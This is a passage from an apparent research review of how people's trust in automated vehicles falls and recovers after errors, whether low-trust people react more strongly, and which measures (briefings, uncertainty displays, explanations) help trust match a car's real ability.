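On a scale from 0 to 1, trust fell from 0.78 to 0.68 after the malfunction and returned to 0.79 after a single overtake. A Beta model that weights failures more heavily than successes can't produce such a quick recovery if an overtake counts as one success, but it could if people counted every uneventful minute in between. The malfunction was harmless and everyone had already experienced one during practice, which may also have helped trust recover.

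In the second experiment, some participants did not experience the malfunction during practice, and their trust still recovered. It fell from 5.60 to 5.13, then rose to 5.55 by the next rating. It ended at 5.96, compared with 6.22 for similar participants who had no malfunction. Kraus's team concludes that the malfunction had no long-term effect, but the groups had only 11 and 13 people, so the comparison could easily miss a lasting loss of a quarter of a point.

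Trust recovered less consistently after takeover requests. In the first experiment, it dipped after the first request and then recovered. After a second request at the end of the drive, it fell and was still falling at the last rating, from 5.72 to 5.12 to 5.02 in the group without a malfunction and from 5.99 to 5.80 to 5.50 in the group with one. The experiment ended there, so it is unclear whether trust would have recovered again. Drivers may have seen the first request as an exception and the second as part of a pattern.

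Mishler (2019), in *Whose Drive Is It Anyway?*, found a slower and less complete recovery. In his simulator, 122 students each took seven automated drives with their hands on the wheel, most lasting five or six minutes, and filled in a trust questionnaire after every drive. Near the end of the fourth drive, a construction zone blocked the lane. The car steered around it in one group, beeped about six seconds beforehand to ask the driver to take over in another, and drove straight on without a warning in the third.

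Trust rose over the first three drives in all the groups. After a single error, it fell among drivers who had to take over and those whose car gave no warning, while it held steady in the group whose car avoided the construction zone. Over the last three drives, trust in the two affected groups recovered a little and leveled off at about where it had been before the first drive.

Mishler's drivers may have regained less trust than those in Ulm because the error they experienced was more severe. Of the 42 people whose car gave no warning, 26 crashed. But nearly everyone who heard the beeps avoided the construction zone, and their trust fell by a statistically similar amount and didn't fully recover either. Too little good driving after the error can't be the reason, because Mishler's participants had three full drives in which to recover.

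A better explanation may be that the beeps came without a stated reason, so drivers couldn't tell whether it would happen again. In *When Robots Say No* (2025), a study of 38 people working with a robot, trust recovered almost fully when the robot explained itself but only partly when it didn't.

### Weeks, months and real roads

Researchers know much less about what happens over longer periods. Qu, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding trust calibration in automated driving*, measured drivers' trust before, during and after simulator sessions that included takeovers, and again four months later. Trust rose during the sessions and had dropped by the follow-up, but it was still higher than before the experiment.

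This looks like forgetting, because the effect of the good experience faded but did not disappear. A model in which trust changes only when the machine succeeds or fails would predict no change over those months. Things the drivers read or heard about automated cars in the meantime may also have affected their trust. The result concerns trust that people had gained, so it doesn't show whether trust lost after an error also returns without further rides. If it does, some of the recovery that seems to come from good experience may be people forgetting the error.

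On real roads, the first drive tends to raise trust a great deal. In *Acceptance and Trust* (2023), Schwindt-Drews, Storms and colleagues had 30 people use Mercedes-Benz's Drive Pilot, a Level 3 system, in commuter traffic on a German motorway. Average trust rose from 4.84 to 6.12 out of 7, even though drivers couldn't always tell why the system had switched itself off or refused to switch on again. But the participants were unusually keen on technology and drove in only one session. *Users' Trust Evolvement in Fully Driverless Robotaxis During First Ride* (2026) studied real robotaxis but, as its title indicates, covers only the first ride.

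Small errors may stop affecting trust once drivers expect them. In *On-road trust and perceived risk in Level 2 automation* (Stapel, Gentner and Happee, 2022), 30 people drove a Toyota Corolla on Dutch roads and reported their trust every 40 seconds. Drivers overruled the car's lane centering about three times a minute, but these conflicts had no effect on their trust. Average trust was about 65 percent, and most drivers disagreed that the automation always acted appropriately. They seem to have treated the steering as an aid that often needs correcting, which is reasonable for a Level 2 system.

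The longest on-road trials measured reliance and attention. In *Behavior change associated with using partial automation among three samples of drivers*, three groups of nine or ten drivers used a car with automated steering and speed control for four weeks. In the last two weeks, drivers were more likely to be distracted or have both hands off the wheel with the automation on than when they drove manually, although the pattern differed between groups. This suggests growing reliance, and possibly overtrust, since drivers using Level 2 automation are supposed to keep watching the road.

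None of these road studies followed people for weeks after a serious error. Some research described as "longitudinal" is also short. Jansen, Colley and Rädler (2025), for example, had participants watch driving videos that simulated a morning and evening commute on each of three days. A proper test would need the same passengers to ride for months and report their trust after each ride. Enough of them would also have to experience an error that the researchers could date and describe, which is hard to arrange because errors are rare and causing a dangerous one would be unethical.

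### Early errors and late ones

An error on someone's first ride might do more harm than the same error on their fiftieth. Proctor's pod experiment is the most direct test of this. Twenty-five people took nine rides of about four minutes each. On the fifth, the pod drove at what looked like a solid wall, stopped abruptly about 15 centimeters away and lost all power. The wall was a fabric sheet with empty space behind it, but the passengers didn't know that until afterward. Another 25 people had the same experience on their first ride.

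Trust fell by about the same amount in both groups after the incident. Among people who had already taken four good rides, it recovered almost at once, and by the seventh ride they trusted the pod more than they had before the incident. People who experienced the incident on their first ride took about seven rides to regain the trust they had reported before riding. By the ninth ride, average trust in the two groups was identical.

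Proctor suggests that four good rides had shown passengers what the pod could do, so they could see the incident as a glitch, while passengers on their first ride had nothing to compare it with. The explanation is plausible, but the two groups took part in separate trials, and Proctor compares their averages without significance tests. The incident was also alarming but not very dangerous.

The Beta model correctly predicts that, after one failure and eight successes, trust at the ninth ride is the same wherever the failure falls, as happened with the pods. This is because order doesn't affect the totals. But the model also predicts a slow recovery for both groups. With the weights used earlier, a passenger who starts at 0.80 would reach 0.86 after four good rides and then need 18 more to make up for the failure, whereas the pod passengers needed two.

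On this evidence, an early error lowers trust only temporarily. But the pod passengers kept riding because they had agreed to take nine rides, whereas a paying passenger can stop after one.

A temporary loss of trust could become lasting if the person stops riding. Suppose someone with the same starting values and weights as before rides only while their trust is at least 0.70. An error on the first ride lowers their trust from 0.80 to 0.62, so they quit and never get the 12 good rides that would have restored it. If the error comes on the tenth ride instead, nine good rides have already raised their trust to 0.89, so it falls to 0.77 and they keep riding. The weights are the same in both cases, but the later error comes when trust is further above the point at which they would quit.

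Trust recovery is hard to measure outside the laboratory because the people who lose the most trust may stop riding. If a robotaxi company surveyed only its current riders, average trust could rise in the months after an error even if nobody's trust had recovered.

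## Do people who trust less react more strongly to errors?

Experiments so far do not show that low trusters lose more trust than high trusters after the same error. One driving study reports this pattern, but it classified people as low trusters partly by their reactions to errors. Other driving studies found no clear difference, and in a luggage-screening task, people who expected machines to be trustworthy reacted more strongly. It is easier to defend the weaker claim that someone with little trust may stop using the car after an error that a high truster would tolerate, even if both lose the same amount of trust.

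### What counts as a stronger reaction

People who react more strongly to an error could lose more points of trust, lose a larger share of their trust, take longer to regain it, or stop using the system. A person can react more strongly in one of these ways and less strongly in another, as Guo and Yang's Beta model shows.

Suppose two passengers base their trust on the same amount of experience (*a* + *b* = 10) and have the same weights, 1 for a good ride and 3 for a failure. The high truster starts at 0.80 and the low truster at 0.40. Both would stop riding if their trust fell below 0.35. The car then makes one error.

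| | High truster | Low truster |
|---|---|---|
| Trust before the error | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| Trust after the error | 0.62 | 0.31 |
| Points lost | 0.185 | 0.092 |
| Share of trust lost | 23% | 23% |
| Good rides needed to recover | 12 | 2 |
| Stops riding | No | Yes |

The high truster loses twice as many points and needs six times as many good rides to recover, yet only the low truster quits. It would take five failures in a row to make the high truster quit. Both lose the same share of their trust. If *n* stands for *a* + *b* and *w* for the failure weight, one failure lowers a trust of *T* by

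*T* × *w* / (*n* + *w*)

so the share lost, *w* / (*n* + *w*), is the same at any starting level.

A low truster can lose as many points as a high truster only if they differ in something besides their starting trust. The low truster could have a failure weight of about 8.6, nearly three times the high truster's, or their trust could rest on about 3.5 units of experience instead of 10. With the heavier failure weight, they need six good rides to recover from the error. If they instead have less experience, each ride changes their trust more, so two good rides are enough. A single good ride before the error would also have raised their trust by 0.13, compared with 0.05 for the low truster with the heavier failure weight.

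People who trust automated vehicles less may well be basing their trust on less experience. In the explanation experiment by Kaufman and colleagues, people who said they knew more about automated vehicles also trusted them more (a correlation of 0.58). Researchers who measure trust only once after an error can't distinguish people who judge errors harshly from people who are new to the technology.

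### Floors and extreme groups

The floor effect is one measurement problem in almost every comparison of people with low and high trust. People who start near the bottom of a trust scale have few points left to lose.

The other is regression to the mean, the tendency of extreme scores to be less extreme the next time. Researchers often form their groups by picking the highest and lowest scorers on a questionnaire. Some of the low scorers got their scores partly by chance, perhaps because they had just read about a crash or misread a question. If a group scored 1.5 points below average, and scores on two occasions have a correlation of 0.8, the group would score about 1.2 points below average the second time, a rise of 0.3 points without any change in what they think. High scorers' results would fall in the same way.

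Floor effects and regression to the mean both make low trusters look less sensitive to errors than they are. Low trusters start near the bottom of the scale, so their ratings can't show the full drop in trust. Regression to the mean also raises their later ratings and lowers those of high trusters. A study that finds no difference between the groups is therefore weaker evidence than it seems against the claim that low trusters react more strongly.

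### Confident and skeptical drivers

The best support for the claim comes from *Clustering Human Trust Dynamics for Customized Real-time Prediction* (Liu, Akash and colleagues, 2021). Participants recruited online watched a recording of a simulated Level 2 car driving through ten intersections. The car usually began to brake more than 60 meters from the stop line and slowed smoothly, but when it made an error, it began less than 25 meters away and braked hard. Participants pressed the spacebar whenever they would have taken over, and rated their trust after each intersection. The analysis covered 138 people who saw errors early enough for the researchers to track both the fall in trust and the recovery.

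A clustering algorithm then grouped participants with similar numbers, producing a "confident" group of 102 and a "skeptical" group of 36. The skeptical group started with less trust and lost it faster after the late braking. They also reported less trust during the recovery, even at intersections where they did not want to take over.

This is almost exactly what the claim predicts, but the way the algorithm formed the groups partly produced the result. It sorted people by 12 measures, one of which was how fast their trust fell after an error. Four more were average trust levels after the errors, which a sharp fall directly lowers. A person who began with average trust and reacted badly to the braking could be placed in the skeptical group because of that reaction. The two groups differed significantly on all 12 measures, as expected when an algorithm uses those measures to separate them.

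The result is only partly circular, because the algorithm could have found two groups that started at different levels of trust and lost it equally fast. Most of the measures described how much people trusted the car and only one described how fast that trust fell, so it is somewhat informative that low trust and fast loss appeared together. A simple test would be to split people by their first rating and compare how their trust fell. Liu and colleagues had the data for this comparison but did not report it. Their one graph that follows both groups through the same drive compares 22 confident participants with only 5 skeptical ones.

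The clusters are more convincing as a tool for prediction. Separate models for the two groups predicted people's trust with about 30 percent less error than a single model for everyone. Splitting people by age, gender or driving style helped much less, and sometimes not at all. So people do seem to differ in how their trust changes, but this doesn't show whether their starting level of trust predicts the direction of that change.

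### Trust lowered by what people have just seen

An experiment can avoid the problem of sorting people by randomly giving them low or high starting trust. Ayoub, Avetisyan and colleagues did this with 42 students in *An Investigation of Drivers' Dynamic Situational Trust in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2021). Half first watched ten videos in which a Level 3 car handled every hazard safely. The other half watched it fail ten times, for instance by crashing into a broken-down truck in fog. Everyone then watched 20 more videos. Each person attended three sessions, and the car failed once in the 20 videos of one session, four times in another and six in the other.

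Average trust fell to between 1.6 and 1.8 on a seven-point scale after ten failures, compared with about 5.3 after ten successes. Most of this gap closed by the next video. Average trust in the group that had seen the failures rose to between 3.3 and 3.9, depending on the session. In the two less reliable sessions, trust in the other group fell to about 4.4. Over the 20 videos, trust depended on how often the car failed but not significantly on which videos people had seen first. The car's reliability affected both groups' trust by about the same amount.

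The researchers tested whether trust fell after a single failure within each group but did not compare the size of the falls. Their test statistics imply that trust fell by an average of about 2.7 standard deviations (of the changes in trust) in the group that began with low trust and about 2.5 in the group that began with high trust. When the next video went well, trust rose by 2.9 standard deviations in the low-trust group and 2.3 in the high-trust group. This calculation treats the 236 failures as independent, although only 42 people rated them, so it is too rough to support fine distinctions. It does suggest that the two groups reacted about equally.

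These students had low trust because they had just watched a car crash repeatedly. That makes them a fair model of someone who has read bad news about robotaxis, but a poor model of someone who has always found machines hard to trust. The failures were also extreme, and a crash into a truck might lower anyone's trust so sharply that differences between people would be hard to see.

The students' ratings followed the car's recent performance, but their choices about whether to take over still reflected the first ten videos they saw. Each video paused halfway, and the students said whether they would take over. They could change their answer after seeing what the car did. The students who had first seen ten failures made choices that matched the car's behavior less often, and they changed their answers more. The car's reliability had no significant effect on either measure. If the same happens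 on real roads, someone with low trust could keep taking over even after their ratings recover from an error.

### Trustful and distrustful drivers

*How the initial level of trust in automated driving impacts drivers' behaviour* (Manchon, Bueno and Navarro, 2022) compared people who differed in trust before the experiment. The researchers emailed a nine-question trust scale to 90 people and invited the 20 most trusting and the 20 least trusting. Each rode for about 30 minutes on a simulated French motorway in a Level 4 car at 130 kilometers per hour. Participants could read, text or play games, but they could not take over.

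Two events interrupted the drive. In one, the car braked hard for roadworks and changed lanes. In the other, it braked even harder behind a slow truck and came within 1.5 seconds of hitting it before it could overtake. The table shows average agreement, on a scale from 1 to 6, with a statement about trusting the system's decisions.

| | Before the drive | After the first event | After the second event | After the drive |
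|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trustful drivers | 4.70 | 4.65 | 5.10 | 5.30 |
| Distrustful drivers | 2.90 | 3.30 | 3.25 | 3.85 |

Changes in trust ratings did not differ significantly between trustful and distrustful drivers. Both groups reported less trust after the truck than after the roadworks, so distrustful drivers distinguished the worse event from the milder one much as trustful drivers did. Trust also depended on the order of the events. When the roadworks came first, trust rose after them and fell back after the truck, but when the truck came first, trust stayed level until the second event.

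This is only mild evidence against the claim. The car handled both events without failing, so the drivers were reacting to frightening but successful driving. With twenty people in each group, the study could easily have missed a moderate difference. Regression to the mean probably also explains part of the rise in the distrustful drivers' ratings.

Regression to the mean is easiest to see on the nine-question scale used to choose the groups. Between the invitation and the end of the drive, average trust on that scale rose by 0.77 points among distrustful drivers and by 0.08 among trustful ones. Manchon and colleagues take this as a sign that distrustful drivers gained more from the experience. But the result would be about the same if everyone's trust had really risen by about 0.42 points and each group had also drifted about 0.35 points toward the average.

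Distrustful drivers watched the road 43 percent of the time, compared with 28 percent for trustful drivers, and both groups watched it more around the two events. The researchers' model of these glances included the driver's group and how close in time each event was, but no interaction between them, so it assumed that both groups reacted equally to the events. The model shows that distrustful drivers watched the road more, but it can't show whether the events changed their behavior more.

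Several other experiments also found that some people trusted less, without showing that they reacted more strongly to errors. In the explanation experiment, people with less prior trust gave the car lower ratings overall, but Kaufman and colleagues did not report whether a wrong explanation lowered their ratings more. Qu and colleagues found that initial trust and a general tendency to trust both had a stable effect on drivers' trust during simulated takeovers. Yang and colleagues did measure changes in their picture-memory task, and people who generally trusted machines adjusted their ratings by about as much as everyone else.

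### Believers, disbelievers and oscillators

Some researchers group people by how their trust changes over time, without assuming that those who start with low trust react more strongly to errors. In their threat-detection study, Chung and Yang call the two unusual types "disbelievers", whose trust stays low, and "oscillators", whose trust swings. Disbelievers' ratings are already so low that an error hardly changes them. Oscillators react strongly, but the definition doesn't require them to start with low trust.

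Much the same types appeared among drivers. In *Building Trust Profiles in Conditionally Automated Driving* (Avetisyan, Ayoub and colleagues, 2023), 70 students played Tetris in a Level 3 driving simulator and rated their trust every 25 seconds. The route had eight hazards or apparent hazards. One group received a valid takeover request each time, a second received four valid requests and four false alarms, and for the third, the car missed four of the hazards.

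A clustering algorithm sorted the students into 23 oscillators, 31 believers and 16 disbelievers. The table gives their average trust, which the researchers converted to a scale from 0 to 1.

| | General tendency to trust | Initial trust in the car | Trust during the drive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oscillators | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.61 |
| Believers | 0.53 | 0.55 | 0.69 |
| Disbelievers | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.45 |

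Oscillators began with the most trust, and their trust was the least stable during the drive. Believers began in the middle, and their trust grew. Disbelievers began with the least, and their trust either fell or stayed low. On this evidence, the people who reacted most strongly were those who began with the most trust.

However, the algorithm also used the type of error each student had experienced, which was the most important single feature for predicting their profile. Error type alone predicted the profile correctly 60 percent of the time. Some oscillators may have had unstable trust because their car kept missing hazards, and some believers may have gained trust because their car never made an error. The algorithm also used people's emotions after the drive, which the errors presumably affected. The profiles therefore reflect both the person and the car's errors, so they can't show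 how the same person would react to a different car.

Avetisyan and colleagues describe disbelievers as people who treated groundless takeover requests as severe malfunctions, while believers were less bothered by them. That would support the idea that people who trust less react more strongly to errors, but the paper doesn't compare how far each group's trust fell after a false alarm. Disbelievers were more likely to say that they tend to find fault with others, but the three groups did not differ significantly in how trusting they said they were as people. This gives little reason to think that people who find it hard to trust in general are the same people who distrust automated cars.

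Clustering can also suggest distinct types of people where none exist, because an algorithm set to find two or three groups will produce them even when trust varies smoothly from one person to the next. *On Modeling Human Trust in Automation* divides people into "followers", who have a high propensity to trust, and "preservers", who have a low one. Liu's team chose two groups partly because two were easiest to interpret.

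### People who expect machines to be perfect

There is good reason to expect that people who trust a machine more will react more strongly to its errors, since the errors fall further short of what they expected. Psychologists call the belief that machines perform almost perfectly the perfect automation schema, and it is one possible explanation for the algorithm aversion that Dietvorst and colleagues found.

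Huber, Lee and colleagues (2015), in *Measuring Individual Differences in the Perfect Automation Schema*, built a questionnaire for this schema that measures high expectations of automation and all-or-none thinking, the view that a machine either works perfectly or is no good. In their experiments with imperfect automated aids, people who scored high on all-or-none thinking lost more trust after the aid made errors. High expectations by themselves did not predict a larger loss.

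This makes the argument about high hopes less convincing, because the important factor was a rigid idea of what an error means, which either a high or a low truster could hold. An all-or-none thinker who has never seen an automated car fail might trust it completely until the first sudden swerve. Another might have read about one robotaxi crash and decided that the technology doesn't work. The second person has low trust before ever riding and may be very sensitive to errors, but a questionnaire after a bad ride would barely detect that sensitivity because their trust is already near the bottom.

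*Individual Differences in the Calibration of Trust in Automation* (2014) provides the strongest evidence that people who trust automation more can also be more sensitive to its reliability. In the experiment, 225 people searched for weapons in 200 X-ray images of luggage with an automated aid whose reliability varied. Those who expected automation to be trustworthy were more sensitive to changes in the aid's reliability, whether it improved or worsened.

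In the Beta model, if everyone had the same weights and the same amount of experience, high trusters would lose more points after a failure, as in the example of the two passengers, but gain fewer after a success. A good ride raises the low truster's trust by 0.055 and the high truster's by only 0.018. People with high expectations in the luggage study responded more in both directions, so a higher starting point on the scale doesn't by itself explain the result. They must have given more weight to what the aid did, or perhaps paid it more attention.

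The difference between the groups disappeared when the researchers changed what people thought had caused the aid's errors. They conclude that blaming errors on causes outside the machine helps people work out when it is reliable. That fits with Luo's passengers, who hardly reacted to traffic jams. The result also suggests that people with high and low expectations may react differently to the same error because they explain it differently. A high truster might ask what was unusual about the situation, while a low truster takes the error as confirming what they already believed and so learns less from it.

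Searching luggage images is very different from riding in a car, where an error can frighten or injure the person. High trusters in the luggage study were also more sensitive in a way most people would welcome, since their trust followed the aid's real ability more closely, which Lee and See call better resolution. A low truster who barely responds to a machine's errors or successes may be ignoring it.

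### What remains of the claim

The evidence that people who trust less lose more points of trust after an error is mixed and mostly weak. The main support is Liu and colleagues' results for skeptical drivers, while the luggage study suggests the opposite. No driving study has sorted people into low and high trusters before an error and then compared the share of trust each group lost. Liu and colleagues also found that skeptical drivers had less trust during the recovery, but that could be because they started with less rather than because they recovered more slowly.

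The version about giving up is the most plausible, because it doesn't require low trusters to be more sensitive to errors, only closer to the point where they would stop. Ayoub's study offers some indirect evidence for it, since the students' choices still reflected a bad start after their ratings had recovered. Manchon and colleagues also cite earlier work by Payre, Cestac and Delhomme suggesting that drivers with low trust are likely to take back control without being asked. But neither study let people abandon a car for good, and it is still a guess that low trusters do so more often after an error.

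A robotaxi company would probably see in its records that more low trusters leave after a fault, and could easily conclude that they are more sensitive to errors. If they are, the company might do best to explain each error with special care. If they are only closer to quitting, a few good rides before the first error would help more. In the example of the two passengers, three good rides would raise the low truster's trust from 0.40 to 0.54, and an error would then lower it to 0.44, still well above 0.35.

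### An experiment that would test it

A fair test would recruit people across the whole range of trust, not just the two ends. It would separately measure their general tendency to trust machines, their trust in automated vehicles, their knowledge of these vehicles, and their all-or-none thinking. Researchers would take these measurements twice with no ride in between, perhaps a week apart, to see how much the scores drift on their own.

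They would then randomly assign people at each level of trust to a car that makes an error or one that doesn't. Regression to the mean and the usual rise in trust with experience affect both groups equally, so comparing the groups removes these effects. The error would have to be the car's own fault, frightening enough to matter and safe enough to be ethical, like the fabric wall in Proctor's pod trials. Everyone would take a few good rides before the error and at least eight after it, and rate their trust after each ride.

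After the error, people would also need to be able to choose between the automated car and a slower alternative on each later trip, so that quitting would make their trips longer. The researchers would keep asking the people who quit to rate their trust. Otherwise, average trust could seem to recover only because people who had lost trust were no longer rating it.

Such an experiment would have to be large. Suppose an error lowers trust by about 0.6 points on a seven-point scale, as in Kraus's simulator, and that people's changes in trust have a standard deviation of 1 point. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting that low trusters lose 0.3 points more than high trusters, researchers would need about 350 people in each of four groups (low and high trusters, with and without an error), or 1,400 in all. Collecting several ratings from each person would reduce this number, but not to the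 40 or so people in the existing simulator studies. Even detecting a difference of 0.6 points would take about 350 people in total.

With enough rides per person, the researchers could estimate each passenger's failure weight and the amount of experience behind their trust, then test whether either is related to their initial trust. Higher failure weights among low trusters would support the original claim. If low trusters instead had less experience behind their trust, their trust would fall a lot after an error and rise a lot after each good ride, and their apparent sensitivity should fade as they ride more. If neither failure weight nor experience differed but low trusters still quit more often after the error, the cause would be that they were closer to their limit.

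## What helps trust match the vehicle's real ability?

In driving simulators, people avoided more crashes or took over more safely when researchers told them about the car's limits or showed them when the system's confidence was lower. It is less clear whether either method brought trust closer to the car's real ability, because researchers more often measure whether trust rose or fell than whether it matched that ability.

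The same problem arises when researchers judge whether a sharp fall in trust after an error is reasonable. They have to compare the driver's trust with the car's record in the same kind of situation.

### Comparing trust with the car's record

Suppose a driver uses a Level 2 system on motorways and in town. The carmaker logs how often the system gets through each situation without her help, and she reports how often she expects it to. One day the system pulls out in front of a van at a junction, and she has to brake.

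| Successes out of 100 | Motorway stretches | Junctions |
|---|---|---|
| The car's record | 99 | 80 |
| What she expects before the error | 99 | 95 |
| What she expects afterward, if she changes her mind only about junctions | 99 | 80 |
| What she expects afterward, if she changes her mind about the whole car | 84 | 80 |

The size of a drop in trust doesn't show whether the drop was reasonable. Before the error, the driver's trust was right on motorways and 15 points too high at junctions. Losing 15 points only at junctions corrects it, but losing 15 points everywhere makes her trust too low on motorways, where she may start driving by hand although the car hardly ever fails. Someone who had expected only 65 successes at junctions would end up 30 points below the car's record after losing 15 points there.

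Her mistake about junctions is easy to make. If a car fails at one junction in five, about one driver in nine would still get through ten in a row without seeing a failure (0.8^10 ≈ 11 percent). Motorway driving wouldn't correct the mistake either. *Trust in automated vehicles* recommends measuring a driver's experience by the number of different situations they have met, not by hours or distance.

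Reliance is harder to compare with the car's record, because a driver using a Level 2 system can safely leave it on at junctions if she watches each one with her foot over the brake. Researchers would have to record where she looks as well as whether the system is on.

*Do engineer perceptions about automated vehicles match user trust?* (Walker, Steinke and colleagues, 2020) compared users' trust with engineers' expectations of reliability in nine urban situations. Three engineers developing a small Level 4 car for a Dutch university campus rated from 1 to 5 how reliably it would handle each situation. Sixty-two people with no experience of automated vehicles then rode in a simulated version, which paused just before each situation so they could rate from 1 to 5 how sure they were that the car could handle it.

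Median trust was one point above the engineers' rating at a junction with a crossing truck and on an uphill road. It was one point below at a crosswalk, at a roadblock and behind a stopped bus. In the other four situations, the two matched.

The engineers were predicting how a car that wasn't yet ready for the road would behave, so their ratings are informed guesses. They also disagreed about the roundabout, which counts as one of the four matches. The median and standard deviation that Walker's team report are possible only if the three engineers rated it 1, 4 and 5, where 1 meant that the car could not safely handle the situation. The riders' median of 4 equals the middle rating, but it would be serious overtrust if the engineer who gave the 1 was right.

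*Measuring and Understanding Trust Calibrations for Automated Systems* (Wischnewski, Krämer and Müller, 2023) reviews 96 publications that tried to calibrate trust. Most compared trust in a more reliable and a less reliable system, and counted trust as calibrated if people trusted the more reliable one more. That result shows that people can tell the systems apart, but they could still trust both far too much.

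Other studies calculated how closely trust follows reliability as reliability changes, but someone who overreacts to every change can still score well on this measure. A few studies worked out the best possible behavior and measured how far people departed from it. In one experiment, people looked for dangerous vehicles in pictures and could hand some of the pictures to an automated aid. Because the researchers rewarded both speed and accuracy, they could tell that handing over 18 pictures was too many and 10 too few. This method comes closest to the definition of calibration, although people may also hand over work to save effort. None of the studies in the survey took place in the field.

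### What overtrust costs

The clearest evidence that extra trust can be dangerous comes from a simulator experiment in which 40 people rode in a Level 3 car on a highway for 17 minutes while doing another task. Before the ride, some received introductory information that raised their trust in the car, and others received information that lowered it. At one point they had to take over to avoid a collision.

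The drivers who had received the trust-promoting information took over 1.15 seconds later on average. A car at 120 kilometers per hour covers about 38 meters in that time. Six of these drivers hit the obstacle, while nobody in the other group did. They had also spent less time looking at the road. It is harder to explain why, in two harmless situations where taking over was optional, the group with more trust reportedly had higher odds of overruling the car, by a factor of 3.65 in one and 5 in the other.

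A long run of good driving can have a similar effect. In another simulator experiment, 24 people took six drives in a car that stopped at every stop sign. The pedals didn't control the car, but people pressed them to show that it was going too fast or too slowly. On the final drive, the car failed to brake for a stop sign. Most people pressed the brake before the stop line. Those who pressed it late had reported more trust during the good drives, with an average rating of 2.42 against 1.68.

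Only about five people responded late, so the comparison is fragile. The researchers had also told everyone that the car was fully self-driving and would stop at intersections. It's hard to blame the late responders' excessive trust on their character, since they believed what they had heard and seen, and that information was wrong.

Wintersberger and Riener (2016), in *Trust in Technology as a Safety Aspect in Highly Automated Driving*, quote a Tesla driver who saw a crash coming but relied on Autopilot, the car's driver assistance system, to deal with it. The driver explained that "when the car slows down correctly 1,000 times, you trust it". A thousand successes in a row are good evidence, but a car that fails three times in 1,000 on average still has a 5 percent chance of slowing down correctly 1,000 times in a row. That car would fail about once a month if it had to slow down for other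 vehicles ten times a day.

### Telling people the limits beforehand

A driver who knows where the car fails can watch more closely there and relax elsewhere. Predictable failures, which Lee and See call "good failures", may also do little harm to trust.

Khastgir, Birrell and colleagues tested this in a simulator at the University of Warwick (*Calibrating Trust through Knowledge*, 2018). Participants sat in the passenger seat of a Level 4 car with an emergency stop button. Each ten-minute run included five hazards, such as a pedestrian who suddenly changed direction. A weak version of the car could handle one of the five, and a strong version could handle four. Participants earned points for time in automated mode and for necessary stops, and lost points for unnecessary stops. They lost 10,000 points for a crash, which also ended the run.

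Twenty-one people rode twice in the weak car and twelve rode twice in the strong one. Before the second run, a researcher explained the car's abilities and limits in plain language. The researcher gave reasons as well as rules so that people could work out where else the car might fail. For example, a cheap camera has trouble in fog, and it has nothing to clear off rain or block bright sun.

| Average | Weak car, before explanation | Weak car, after | Strong car, before explanation | Strong car, after |
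|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the car (0 to 100) | 32.4 | 65.4 | 54.2 | 70.5 |
| Accidents per run | 1.00 | 0.38 | 0.58 | 0.42 |
| Unnecessary stops per run | 0.47 | 2.67 | 1.73 | 1.36 |

The most encouraging result is that accidents with the weak car fell. All 21 participants crashed on the first run, but only eight crashed on the second.

The trust ratings are much less encouraging. Before the explanation, people trusted the strong car 22 points more than the weak one. Afterward the gap was only 5 points, even though the strong car could handle four times as many hazards. Trust in the weak car, which failed at four hazards out of five, had doubled. If anything, people had become worse at telling a good car from a bad one, although Khastgir's team suggest that the ratings converged because people had calibrated their trust. Perhaps people were rating how well they and the car managed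 together, but the researchers asked about that separately, and those ratings did not rise significantly.

The design makes it hard to credit the explanation with all of the improvement. The 15 people in the control group got no explanation on either ride, but they switched between the weak and the strong car, so nobody rode twice in the same car without it. Some people may have avoided a second crash because they had met the hazards before. Everyone who rated the weak car after the first run had just crashed in it, which alone could explain the low ratings. Those crashes also cut the first runs short, leaving less time for unnecessary stops.

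Kraus et al. found that trust dipped after takeover requests and malfunctions, and that advance information prevented these dips. However, a malfunction may be good evidence that the car deserves less trust. Li and colleagues studied how a car's reliability is framed as well as the reliability itself. Framing could also change trust without any change in the car.

People who know a system's limits don't always act on them. For *I will raise my hand and say 'I over-trust Autopilot'*, Nordhoff and Hagenzieker (2024) interviewed 103 users of Level 2 systems, including Tesla's Autopilot and Full Self-Driving Beta. Tesla had emailed the Beta users that the software "may do the wrong thing at the worst time" and that they must keep their hands on the wheel. Some users understood their system correctly and still misused it, as the driver quoted in the title admits. A better explanation of the limits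 wouldn't correct this kind of misuse. Participants came through social media groups and word of mouth, so the study can't establish how common it is.

### Showing uncertainty while driving

A briefing before the drive can't show the driver what the car is having trouble with at a given moment. Kunze, Summerskill and colleagues, in *Automation Transparency*, added a heart to the dashboard of a simulated Level 3 car that pulsed 50 times a minute in clear air and 140 times in thick fog, which interferes with the car's sensors. Thirty-four people, some with the heart display and some without, rode for 20 minutes while searching for shapes on a tablet. Near the end, in thick fog, the car signaled them to take over seven seconds before it would have hit a stopped vehicle.

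People with the display trusted the car less as visibility worsened, while those without it trusted the car about as much in thick fog as in clear air. Those with the display also looked at the road more in fog, and after they took over, their minimum time to collision averaged 2.8 seconds, compared with 1.6 seconds for the others.

Of all the remedies, this display is the most likely to have improved calibration, because trust changed with conditions and didn't simply rise. Lee and See would call this better resolution. But nobody measured how much worse the simulated car drove in fog. The researchers used a formula to tie the heart rate to visibility, and they staged the only failure when the heart was beating fastest. If the car had failed in clear air while the heart was beating slowly, the display might have done harm by encouraging drivers to look away.

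The display also took attention. Before the takeover request, drivers spent about 12 percent of the time looking at it, and they solved fewer puzzles than the other group even in clear air. They reported more effort and particularly disliked having to keep checking for changes. People might well stop checking after a few months of safe driving.

Earlier experiments used simpler signals. Kunze's team describe one by Helldin and colleagues (2013), in which seven bars showed how able the car was to keep driving itself. Drivers who saw the bars looked away from the road for longer than other drivers but took back control faster. Walker's team report that these drivers also trusted the car less. A measure that lowers trust can therefore still go with safer use.

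Another idea is to show people what the car has detected. When Walker and colleagues asked their riders what extra information they wanted, about a third of the answers mentioned this. The team also cite an earlier study in which showing people the objects in the car's path increased trust, but an increase alone doesn't make trust better calibrated. The best reason for such a display is that a passenger who sees a pedestrian on the road but not on the screen has good grounds to trust the car less at that moment. A fair test would leave some pedestrians off the screen and check whether passengers noticed.

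### Explaining actions before they happen

If a car says "slowing for roadworks" before it brakes, the passenger has time to look for the roadworks and decide whether the reason makes sense. An explanation afterward can only account for what the car has already done. Pradhan, Yang, Robert and their co-authors had 32 people ride in a simulator with explanations before the car acted, with explanations afterward, and with none.

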